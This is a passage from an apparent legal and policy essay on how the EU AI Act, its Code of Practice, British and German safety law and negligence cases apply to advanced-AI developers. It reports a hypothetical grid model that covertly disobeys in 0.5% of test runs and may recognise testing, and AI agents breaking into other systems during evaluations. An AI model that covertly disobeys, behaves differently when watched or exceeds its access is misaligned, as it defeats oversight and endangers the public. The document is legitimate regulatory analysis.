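| Ordinary cost-benefit test | When the yearly chance of disaster reaches 1 in 50 (£200 million ÷ £10 billion) |
| Gross disproportion, with a factor of 10 | When it reaches 1 in 500 (£200 million ÷ £100 billion) |
| Technical feasibility alone | At any level, provided that the risk is known or reasonably foreseeable |

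Only the technical reading lets the regulator avoid estimating the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure. That is a practical reason to prefer it for the most dangerous systems, even though it has no stopping point. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would instead give risk more weight than cost and resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution. Their approach would probably also require the measure in the example, since the company cannot show that the chance of disaster is low.

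### When feasible measures leave too much risk

Teichmann claims that a high-risk system should not be deployed if state-of-the-art measures cannot reduce its residual risk to an acceptable level. For advanced AI, this limit may matter more than the dispute over cost, because the measures developers can take may not reduce the risk enough.

The structure of Article 9(5) supports him. Its first sentence requires measures that leave an acceptable residual risk, and technical feasibility appears only afterwards, in the rules for choosing those measures. Therefore, if the remaining risk is unacceptable even after the provider has done everything feasible, the system does not comply with the Act and the provider may not put it on the market. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reached a similar conclusion about the draft, and would compare the remaining risk with the system's benefits.

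Article 9(3) is the main textual obstacle. If Article 9 concerns only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate, a company might argue that it doesn't cover an uncontrollable risk. The risks that are hardest to control would then be exempt from the test of acceptability, which would be perverse.

The argument fails for the example developer. Its training made covert disobedience much rarer, so the company can mitigate the risk even though it cannot eliminate it. Article 9(5)(b) also requires controls for "risks that cannot be eliminated", which would make little sense if the Article did not cover such risks. The exclusion could still help a company whose system posed a danger that no design change or warning could reduce, but such dangers are probably rare, because a provider can nearly always restrict what a system is connected to.

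Restricting the system may also be the practical way to deal with an unacceptable risk. The developer in the example could let its model advise the grid's human operators without switching anything itself, or install conventional circuit protection that the model cannot override. Teichmann's conclusion would then apply only to the original design, and the company could still sell a safer one.

A bigger weakness is that Article 9(5) does not say who judges whether the risk is acceptable, or by what limit. In practice the provider judges first. For most Annex III uses, including electricity supply, the provider also assesses its own system before sale. Under Article 9(8) it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The example developer's model would fail if the developer had set its limit for covert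 disobedience at 0.1% of runs, but would pass if the limit were 1%. An authority would then have to show that 1% was inappropriate for a system that protects a power grid.

Under Article 82, the authorities can intervene later if a system meets all the requirements but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and they must then make the company remove the risk. This power resembles a British prohibition notice, since the authority does not have to prove a breach. But the authority must first discover the danger, whereas a German nuclear regulator decides before construction starts.

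The 2026 amending law contains a stricter rule. It bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and also demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently less likely. A provider that used the best known filters would still break the law if they did not work well enough. A similar rule for covert disobedience would make the developer bear the risk that the best known methods are inadequate, but someone would have to decide how much reduction was sufficient and how to demonstrate it in a model that may recognise when it is being tested.

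### How much of alignment the duties cover

Whether the requirements apply depends on a system's intended purpose, which the provider largely chooses. The definition of intended purpose, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 8 Compliance with the requirements*, covers the use specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the example developer sells its model as a general office assistant and excludes every high-risk use, Articles 8, 9 and 15 do not apply, but all three apply when the same model is used in the grid system, even though its tendency to disobey is the same.

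A customer can also change the system's purpose. If a power company turned the office assistant into a grid protection system, Article 25 would make the power company the provider, with all a provider's duties but little ability to retrain the model. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider normally has to cooperate, for example by disclosing known failure modes and giving technical access for testing. The developer in the example would then have to disclose its 0.5% figure. But this duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the documentation could leave the power company without the information it needs.

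Even for a high-risk system, Article 9 deals only with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Alignment is broader, because a system can depart from what people intend without harming anyone. Article 9 would clearly apply if the grid system secretly ignored an instruction to cut power to a damaged line. If it secretly ignored an instruction about the format of a report, it would also be misaligned, but it would hardly create a risk that Article 9 covers.

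The Act less clearly covers dangers unrelated to a system's purpose. A recruitment tool might break into another company's network while sorting job applications, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Article 9(2)(a) could cover this, since the risk arises while the customer uses the tool as intended and similar incidents have made it foreseeable. But the testing rules concentrate on whether a system performs consistently for its intended purpose, so a provider could test thoroughly for unfair rankings without ever checking whether its tool attacks computers.

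Article 15 adds less than the word "robustness" suggests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that robustness and cybersecurity both mean resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. The cybersecurity rules deal with outsiders who poison training data, craft misleading inputs or steal confidential information. A model that accurately pursued the wrong goal under difficult conditions, without interference from hackers, could satisfy much of the Article.

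A regulator's best argument under Article 15 would rest on the duty to perform consistently throughout the system's life. A model that obeys during tests but not in use does not perform consistently, and its declared accuracy may also be wrong. This interpretation would make concealment itself a breach, though the regulator would first have to detect it.

Another gap is that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The requirements for high-risk systems would therefore not have covered the OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot during training. Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, sets duties that depend on a model's capabilities, whatever its intended purpose.

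## "State of the art" for the most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models. These models can do many different jobs, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Under Article 55(1), the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses
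- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Only the duty to evaluate mentions the state of the art, and the Act does not define the phrase there either. The duty to mitigate does not specify how far the provider must reduce the risk.

### The Code of Practice

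A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it with feedback from AI companies and civil society. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

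The Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with the duties in Article 55. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would owe these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that within a few years the threshold of 10²⁵ operations might cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced.

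### Beyond best practice

The chapter's glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

Article 8's rules for high-risk systems refer to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a method probably has to be settled knowledge before a provider must take account of it. Under the Code, by contrast, a method that every provider accepts is only best practice, and a signatory that uses only such methods falls short wherever the Code demands the state of the art. The new training methods in Chen and colleagues' study could therefore count as state of the art under the Code, but probably not under Article 8.

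The Code's definition is closest to *Stand der Technik*, the most advanced workable methods, on the German scale. Its reference to research pushes it towards the stricter nuclear standard, but a forefront includes only what somebody has already achieved, so the definition cannot cover a protection that nobody knows how to build.

The glossary applies only to the chapter, so it does not settle what "state of the art" means in Article 55 or Article 8. A court could give the phrase a less demanding meaning in a case against a company that had not signed.

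### Strict about measuring risk, looser about reducing it

The Code does not demand the state of the art everywhere.

| Task | Standard | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating a safety and security framework, which sets out how the provider manages systemic risk | State of the art | Measures 1.1 and 1.3 |
| Testing the model | At least state of the art | Measure 3.2 |
| Modelling how the model could cause harm | At least state of the art | Measure 3.3 |
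| Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is | At least state of the art | Measure 3.4 |
| Monitoring the model after release | Appropriate | Measure 3.5 |
| Safety mitigations | Appropriate | Measure 5.1 |

The testing rules address some known weaknesses of alignment tests. Providers must include open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. They must also choose tests whose results indicate how the model behaves outside the test, for example by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. But even the best available evaluation methods give only weak evidence about covert disobedience.

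Measure 5.1, the rule on safety mitigations, matters most for alignment. It requires mitigations to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough to withstand people who try to defeat them. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether the provider uses best practice, the state of the art or something newer. The measure's examples include filtering training data, limiting access to vetted users, and giving quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, though no developer can yet give such guarantees for a large language model. Signatories may choose among these examples or use other mitigations.

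Recital (a), in the chapter's introduction, narrows that choice. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Ordinary tests might be enough for a simple danger, for instance if they show that a model lacks the knowledge to help anyone make a nerve agent. But nobody can conclusively rule out that an advanced model is misaligned, so the state of the art becomes the normal minimum for alignment.

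A provider could still argue about the word "often", and a recital guides how a commitment is interpreted but does not add a new one. The provider could also cite another recital, under which its efforts should be proportionate to the risk. But that recital does not mention the provider's costs, and an uncertain risk of mass death is a poor reason to do less. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to record why they relied on best practice, the state of the art or something newer, so the European AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies, can ask for the reasons later.

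### Loss of control as a listed risk

Signatories must analyse four risks for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists misalignment with human intent or values as one possible cause, among others such as deception and resistance to having goals changed.

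The Code therefore treats misalignment as a source of risk and contains no commitment to produce an aligned model. Like Article 9, it covers disobedience only where this creates danger.

The Code does, however, require signatories to tell the AI Office how they intend each model to behave. Their report on each model must set out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which requests it should refuse.

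### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, each provider sets its own test for acceptable risk. For a listed risk such as loss of control, it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. One tier might cover models that can carry out long tasks alone, and a higher tier might cover models that can disable the software monitoring them. At least one tier must be one that the current model has not reached. The provider may add other criteria, such as a limit on how often the model misbehaves.

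The provider then has to justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin. The margin must allow for three kinds of error:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may have missed what it can do.
- The safeguards may fail, or someone (or the model itself) may get round them.

Measure 4.2 lets the provider continue developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the provider must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model. It must also add mitigations and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

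This goes further than a duty to use the best methods, because a signatory that had applied every known technique would still have to stop if too much risk remained, as under section 7 of Germany's nuclear law. In Germany a public authority made that judgement, but under the Code the company judges its own product. The company does not need a risk threshold expressed as a probability, like HSE's, because Measure 3.4 also accepts an estimate such as "moderate".

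The company also does not have to wait for permission to release the model. It must give the AI Office its report on the model by the time it puts the model on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version with the justification without delay. The Office can challenge a weak justification, but customers may already be using the model by then.

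### Who decides what the state of the art is

The Code does not specify who determines where the forefront lies. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the think tank The Future Society, argues that experts should determine this through scientific debate, and that providers' practice alone cannot settle it.

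They argue from the glossary, where best practice is whatever providers accept and the state of the art goes beyond it. If providers' acceptance also determined the state of the art, the two terms would mean the same thing, so approval has to come from a wider group that includes academics, civil society and independent specialists. Anyone, including a provider, could advance the state of the art with a claim that had survived peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of experts.

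This is a good reading of the text, but it shows only that acceptance by providers is not enough. Experts disagree about alignment, and somebody has to choose between their views. The memo gives that task to the AI Office, advised by the Scientific Panel of independent experts. The executive would settle scientific disputes, as it does under the Wyhl judgment.

The memo proposes three criteria for including a measure in the state of the art:

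- **Availability:** providers must be able to adopt the measure, so it cannot be purely aspirational.
- **Proportionality:** the measure should offer the best balance between effectiveness and burden. Where the risk is high or uncertain, precaution justifies more demanding measures even at greater cost.
- **Verifiability:** people outside the company must be able to check the claims made for it.

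Proportionality brings the provider's burden into the test, although the Code's recital refers only to proportion to risk. The memo's rule on uncertainty limits the weight of that burden. A provider could seldom rely on cost alone where the risk is loss of control, because nobody can estimate its probability well.

According to The Future Society, the AI Office should also keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. A provider could then look up what the Office expected, and an outside researcher could see which gaps remained. To keep the register current, the Office would monitor new risks, collect evidence from anyone who had a solution and announce each change. The Office could update the register much faster than the EU revises its reference documents for factories. However, a provider might be tempted to do only what the register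 listed.

### Is alignment "available"?

The memo's first criterion gives different answers for different methods.

| Method | Available? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback or written principles | Yes, but probably only best practice | Leading developers already use it routinely |
| Classifiers that read a model's activations | Yes | OpenAI already runs them on a large scale |
| Training methods found by AI agents | Probably | They are cheap, but nobody has shown that the gains survive long training on other tasks |
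| A safety case as rigorous as those in aviation | No | OpenAI itself treats this as an aspiration |
| A method that reliably aligns an advanced model | No | Nobody has one |

A provider could adopt every available method, meet the state of the art and still release a misaligned model. Limiting the standard to available methods is sensible, because a rule that demanded an impossible method would give companies no guidance on what to do next. But it also means the state of the art can only require a provider to do as well as anyone can. Any obligation to stop when that is not enough has to come from Measure 4.2.

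The memo defines availability more broadly than environmental law does. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, a whole sector must be able to use a technique at bearable cost, while the memo's test is whether adoption is technically feasible. A safeguard that had worked at one laboratory might therefore qualify before it became common. The memo would also accept partial disclosure where publishing a method would make it less effective, so secrecy would not automatically exclude a method from the state of the art.

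Providers could also abuse the criterion. They know most about what is feasible, and could call a safeguard aspirational because they disliked it. The verifiability requirement should apply to that claim too, so that a provider has to show why it could not make the method work.

### What the Commission can do

Providers have had to meet the Article 55 duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the Commission's powers.

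| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. Before it orders measures under Article 93, it normally holds talks in which the provider can offer commitments, and it can make those commitments binding.

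The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received safety questions and about 20 had received copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, the use of outside evaluators and monitoring after release.

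The break-ins by AI agents then drew attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could recall models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily supplied documents and that the AI Office had found these insufficient. On 6 November the Office sent further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Office asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

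Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission was still analysing the answers to its August questions, and that she described investigations as a possible next step. By late November, the only reported enforcement was questions, with no fines or orders.

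The Commission may have trouble going further. Constantin reports that lawyers think the incidents fall under the Act's exemption for pre-market research because they happened during tests. The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, and that a model already on sale does not become exempt when its developer tests it again. The Code supports a broad reading, since signatories promise to manage risk during development and before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. The scope of the exemption matters for alignment because developers have most control over a model while they are still training it.

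The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit alone. In November, campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders to complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

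### Companies that have not signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek do not appear on the Commission's list of signatories.

Article 55 binds every company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. A company that has not signed the Code has to show by other adequate means that it complies, and the Commission would probably judge it against the Code anyway. Georgetown University's research centre CSET described the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that could shape expectations worldwide.

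A non-signatory still has more room to argue, because it has not accepted the Code's demanding definition of the state of the art or promised to stop when a risk is unacceptable. Article 55 requires it to mitigate systemic risks but contains no express rule about the risk that remains after mitigation. To keep a dangerous model off the market, the Commission would have to use its powers under Article 93 and justify doing so.

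### The example developer under Measures 4.1 and 4.2

If the example developer has signed the Code and its model counts as one with systemic risk, the developer has to analyse loss of control. It cannot dismiss the risk when its own tests have found covert disobedience. But it does not have to estimate the yearly chance of disaster, because the Code accepts a verbal rating.

Suppose a company sets a limit for covert disobedience of 1% of test runs. If it measures a rate of 0.5% over only 1,000 runs, it does not pass once a safety margin for statistical uncertainty is included, because the true rate could still be above 1%. If it ran 10,000 tests and 50 showed disobedience, the upper end of the range for the true rate would fall to about 0.7%, which is below the limit.

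The margin also has to allow for the error that arises if a model recognises when it is being tested, and nobody knows how large that error is. As in the German licensing case, the company would do better to show that the model could not reach anything dangerous.

Under Measure 5.1 of the Code, the company could choose other mitigations instead of the £200 million measure, such as restricting access to vetted customers, if these made the risk acceptable. For a general release, recital (a) favours the £200 million measure, because the company cannot conclusively rule out loss of control with anything less. The measure is technically feasible, so it would satisfy the memo's test of availability, and independent researchers would have to confirm that it works. The company could have to adopt it under the Code without anyone estimating the yearly chance of disaster, whereas in Britain it would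 have to do so only once that chance reached about 1 in 500.

Even then, the measure would only halve a risk of unknown size, and the company could proceed only if it determined that the remaining risk was acceptable. A cautious company would conclude that it could not justify an unrestricted release, but a less cautious one could write a justification, launch the model and wait to see whether the AI Office objected.

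The maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover, might not deter the company. It would exceed the £200 million cost of delay only if turnover were above about £6.7 billion. With a turnover of £1 billion, it would be £30 million. A recall is a more serious threat, because it would take away the revenue the company released the model early to earn.

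## Who sets the standard when a few developers hold the knowledge

A person harmed by a company's carelessness can sue it for negligence even if no statute or code of practice binds the company. The court decides whether the company took reasonable care partly by looking at what others in the same trade did. In advanced AI, a handful of companies create current practice and keep part of it private.

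### The tugs without radios

On 7 March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* headed north from Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge before New York. A gale caught them off Atlantic City the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank after its crew had left.

Four other tugs with similar tows set out the same afternoon, and all sheltered behind the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had heard the government's weather reports by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but these were the captains' own sets, one of them home-made, and neither worked properly. One of these two captains admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the reports, and the other that he quite likely would have.

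No statute required such tugs to carry a radio, but in *The T.J. Hooper* the trial judge, Coxe (1931), found the owner at fault because the use of radio on coastal tugs amounted "almost to a universal practice". One captain had put the share at 90%. On this reasoning, the owner was at fault for falling below the custom of the trade.

On appeal, Judge Learned Hand (1932, *The T. J. Hooper*) also blamed the barges, whose pumps had failed, but upheld the finding against the tugs. He saw the custom differently, because most of the radios belonged to captains and only one company supplied them to its tugs. In the passage that made the case famous, quoted in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end say what care requires.

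Hand did not need to overrule a settled custom, because he found none. Some tugs had radios and some did not. Since some owners had thought a radio necessary, the court could say that they were right and the others too slack. A suitable set was also cheap, and reliable if maintained.

Later writers often cite *The T.J. Hooper* as a case in which a court condemned what everybody did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the liability of AI developers, describes going without a radio as common practice. That fits Hand's account of what owners supplied, but Coxe, the trial judge, found that nearly every tug had a radio on board. The safer reading is that a careful minority's practice can count against everyone else.

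A claimant could use that reading against an AI company. OpenAI runs classifiers that check its models' activations, at an estimated 20% extra computation, so a rival without them would have to explain why it thought them unnecessary. But any tug owner could buy a radio, whereas a safeguard developed inside one laboratory may not be for sale. The captains' admissions also showed that working radios would have saved the barges, and few witnesses could say as confidently that a classifier would have prevented an AI disaster.

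### The noise in the knitting factories

The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) concerned the opposite situation, in which an employer had followed official guidance and a worker suffered harm anyway. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, at 15. For 18 years she worked in noise of about 85 decibels, averaged over the day, which slightly damaged her hearing.

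A 1972 government code of practice set the limit at 90 decibels. Mrs Baker was exposed to roughly a third of the sound energy that the code allowed, since each increase of three decibels doubles the energy. The code warned that its limit would not necessarily remove all risk, and by 1976 employers could use published tables to estimate how many workers would lose some hearing at noise levels below the limit. The trial judge rejected cost as a reason for not offering ear protectors because they were cheap.

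English law lets an employer follow a recognised practice unless it is clearly bad, and judges are meant to be slow to blame an employer for not doing more than the rest of its industry. But the employer must keep up with developing knowledge, and an employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to do more than average about it.

The Court held by three votes to two that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when the terms of a stricter European directive became widely known. It allowed employers two more years to introduce protection, so their duty began on 1 January 1990. Lord Dyson stressed that an expert committee had written the code and that the whole industry, including the factory inspectors, treated 90 decibels as the standard. He added that a code might give no defence if heavy lobbying had weakened it, if the whole field was apathetic,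 or if it had fallen behind the science.

Lord Kerr dissented because the code itself stated that some workers might suffer harm below the limit. An engineer had testified that he advised companies on complying with the code rather than on avoiding foreseeable risk. Kerr thought employers should have asked about the risk. An AI developer is open to the same criticism if it checks its model against each measure of the EU's Code of Practice and never asks what else the model might do.

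Two larger employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had to act five years earlier than the rest. The trial judge found that by the beginning of 1983 they understood the danger below 90 decibels, so they would have been liable from the beginning of 1985. Courtaulds' legal department and medical officer had strongly recommended ear protectors for anyone exposed to more than 85 decibels. A calculation in an internal memorandum at Pretty Polly had put the risk-free level at 80 or below.

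Lord Mance objected that neither company had discovered anything new. He argued that they had only taken a known risk more seriously than their competitors, and were now being blamed for not doing enough about it. He had no majority on this point, so the UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's dates. He did accept that an employer should owe more if its extra resources or diligence produced new knowledge.

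### What custom exists among AI developers

A developer sued in Britain could not point to an official code on alignment like the one on noise. The EU's Code of Practice is the nearest equivalent, but it would offer less protection. The noise code set a limit of 90 decibels, whereas the EU's Code lets a company choose its own test for acceptable risk. A company that followed the EU's Code would still have to defend the test it had chosen.

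Developers' own safety policies provide better evidence of custom. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, compared the policies of twelve companies in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in 2024. All twelve described safeguards for released models. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Only three, Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, listed misalignment or loss of control among the dangers they covered, so a company whose policy ignored alignment was following the majority in this group.

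A published template for a safety policy would not set the standard either. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers companies wording based mainly on the EU's Code, but METR does not believe that the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore follow a respected template without showing that its model was reasonably safe.

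Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry legal weight in the United States, because courts there judge negligence by reasonable practice, not just common practice. This is plausible, but a company can cite a standard it met in its defence, just as a victim can cite one the company ignored.

The example developer would struggle to present itself as an ordinary member of the trade. It measured covert disobedience in 0.5% of test runs of its own model, and nobody else had that information. Even on Lord Mance's narrower view, this is fresh knowledge, so a court could expect more from the developer than from a rival that had read only the published research.

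### Keeping the standard low together

A few leading companies can keep a standard low without conspiring. If each declines an expensive safeguard, all of them can cite its absence as common practice. They can also lobby against stricter rules, as Courtaulds did when it opposed the first European proposal on noise.

Under Hand's principle in negligence law, a trade cannot set its own test, and under Lord Dyson's exceptions, following a code that lobbying had weakened would not protect a developer. A regulator could also ask independent experts to define good practice, as the Oxford memo on the EU's Code proposes. Alternatively, a legislature could set a target beyond current practice, as Congress did for car exhaust.

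The courts' answer depends on someone outside the companies knowing what was possible. In the tugboat case, other captains could describe their radios to the judge. Kierans and colleagues say AI laboratories disclose so little about their safety measures and testing that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to check their claims. A claimant can obtain internal documents once a case begins, but by then the harm has happened, and the most useful documents may belong to a competitor that nobody is suing.

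Having so few companies also helps claimants. If four developers lead the field and one adopts and publishes a safeguard, a quarter of the trade has shown that it works in practice, and Hand's reasoning then applies to the other three. Claimants would lose this advantage if all four kept their methods secret, or if the careful company didn't publish for fear of helping people defeat the safeguard.

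### Learning more and owing more

The trial judge in Baker acknowledged that it was unattractive to treat employers with safety departments more harshly than those that "wallow in relative ignorance", but thought it inevitable when liability depends on what each employer understood. An executive who read the judgment might conclude that it was safer not to investigate.

Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. An AI company could overlook a problem by testing less. Suppose a rival's model covertly disobeys in 0.5% of runs, as often as the example developer's. The rival would have about a 61% chance of finding nothing in 100 independent runs, but less than a 1% chance in 1,000. By running only 100, it would probably avoid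 the knowledge that would raise its duty, and could truthfully say it had seen no disobedience.

The law considers what a company ought to have known as well as what it knew. A developer that ignored published research would fall short of this standard, but the standard works less well for facts that only the developer's own tests could uncover. In Baker, an ordinary employer was not at fault for failing to ask which of its workers were at risk, because the official code made the question seem unnecessary.

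Another reply is that a company's knowledge makes it liable only if it fails to act. The judge gave Courtaulds and Pretty Polly two years to introduce ear protectors, which cost little. This is less reassuring for the example developer, whose further measure would cost £200 million and whose model may be on the market for less than two years.

A legislature could remove much of the incentive to avoid testing by making it compulsory and specifying how thorough it must be. A company would then breach its duty if it ran 100 tests when the law required 10,000, whatever the results. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Keeping test results out of court would encourage companies to test more, but it would deprive victims of their best evidence.

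### "Our rivals would go ahead anyway"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company promises as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR had counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, based on an older version of the policy.

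There is a serious argument for such a condition. If a careful company stops and a careless one does not, the public may face the same danger from a worse model, and the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops. But every company can make the same argument, and if each may continue because the others will, none has a duty to stop.

Under the British test, a company may weigh the sacrifice a measure requires against the risk it removes. If a measure delays a release, sales lost to a rival could count as part of that sacrifice, because the measure caused the loss. But HSE does not consider whether a company can afford a measure or whether its project would remain viable, so the fear of falling behind rivals would not count separately.

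The claim that a rival would do more harm is different, because it concerns the benefit of the measure. In the running example, the £200 million measure averts 5,000 × *p* expected deaths a year. If the delay raised the rival's yearly chance of causing a similar disaster by *q*, the net benefit would be

5,000 × *p* − 10,000 × *q*

Suppose *p* is 1 in 100. Without a rival, the measure averts 50 expected deaths a year, and the company would have to spend up to £1 billion on it. If *q* were 1 in 250, the net benefit would fall to 10 expected deaths averted a year and the limit to £200 million, exactly the cost of the measure. If *q* were 1 in 200, there would be no net benefit.

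A court should be reluctant to accept this calculation, because the company would have to prove both probabilities and nobody can measure either. HSE also excludes from a company's own duty the risks that arise from choices the company cannot control, such as rail passengers switching to cars. If the company cannot be blamed for the rival's risk, it should not get credit for preventing it. Likewise, in Baker the Supreme Court endorsed an earlier judge's statement that an employer does not escape liability simply by proving that others are just as negligent.

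Courtaulds opposed the European limit because of cost and competition, without denying that the noise was harmful. The trial judge treated this as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A developer that announced it would continue without adequate safeguards because a rival was close behind could create similar evidence against itself.

The factual claim that rivals would go ahead anyway has become harder to defend since September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). OpenAI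 then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, showing that a leading company could give up a launch while its competitors kept theirs.

If both companies carry out the promise about evaluators, a claimant could argue that some of the trade now considers this a necessary precaution, like the radio. A coordinated slowdown is much further away. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A company can therefore still say that some rivals have made no binding promise to stop, though it can no longer assume that all of them would continue.

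### What American state laws ask for

American states have taken different positions on whether a developer must be careful or only open about what it does.

| Law | Main demand | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Duty of effort |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Duty to disclose, plus a duty of effort at a level the company sets |
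| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Similar to SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo audits | Duty to submit to checking |

SB 1047 would have created the clearest duty of effort. Developers of the largest models would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. A court could have considered how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, but the comparison would not have been conclusive. This was close to Hand's position on custom. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

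California's replacement, SB 53, requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company defines its risk thresholds and how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not say how strict the thresholds must be or require the company to go beyond the consensus, so the developers it regulates largely decide what it requires of them.

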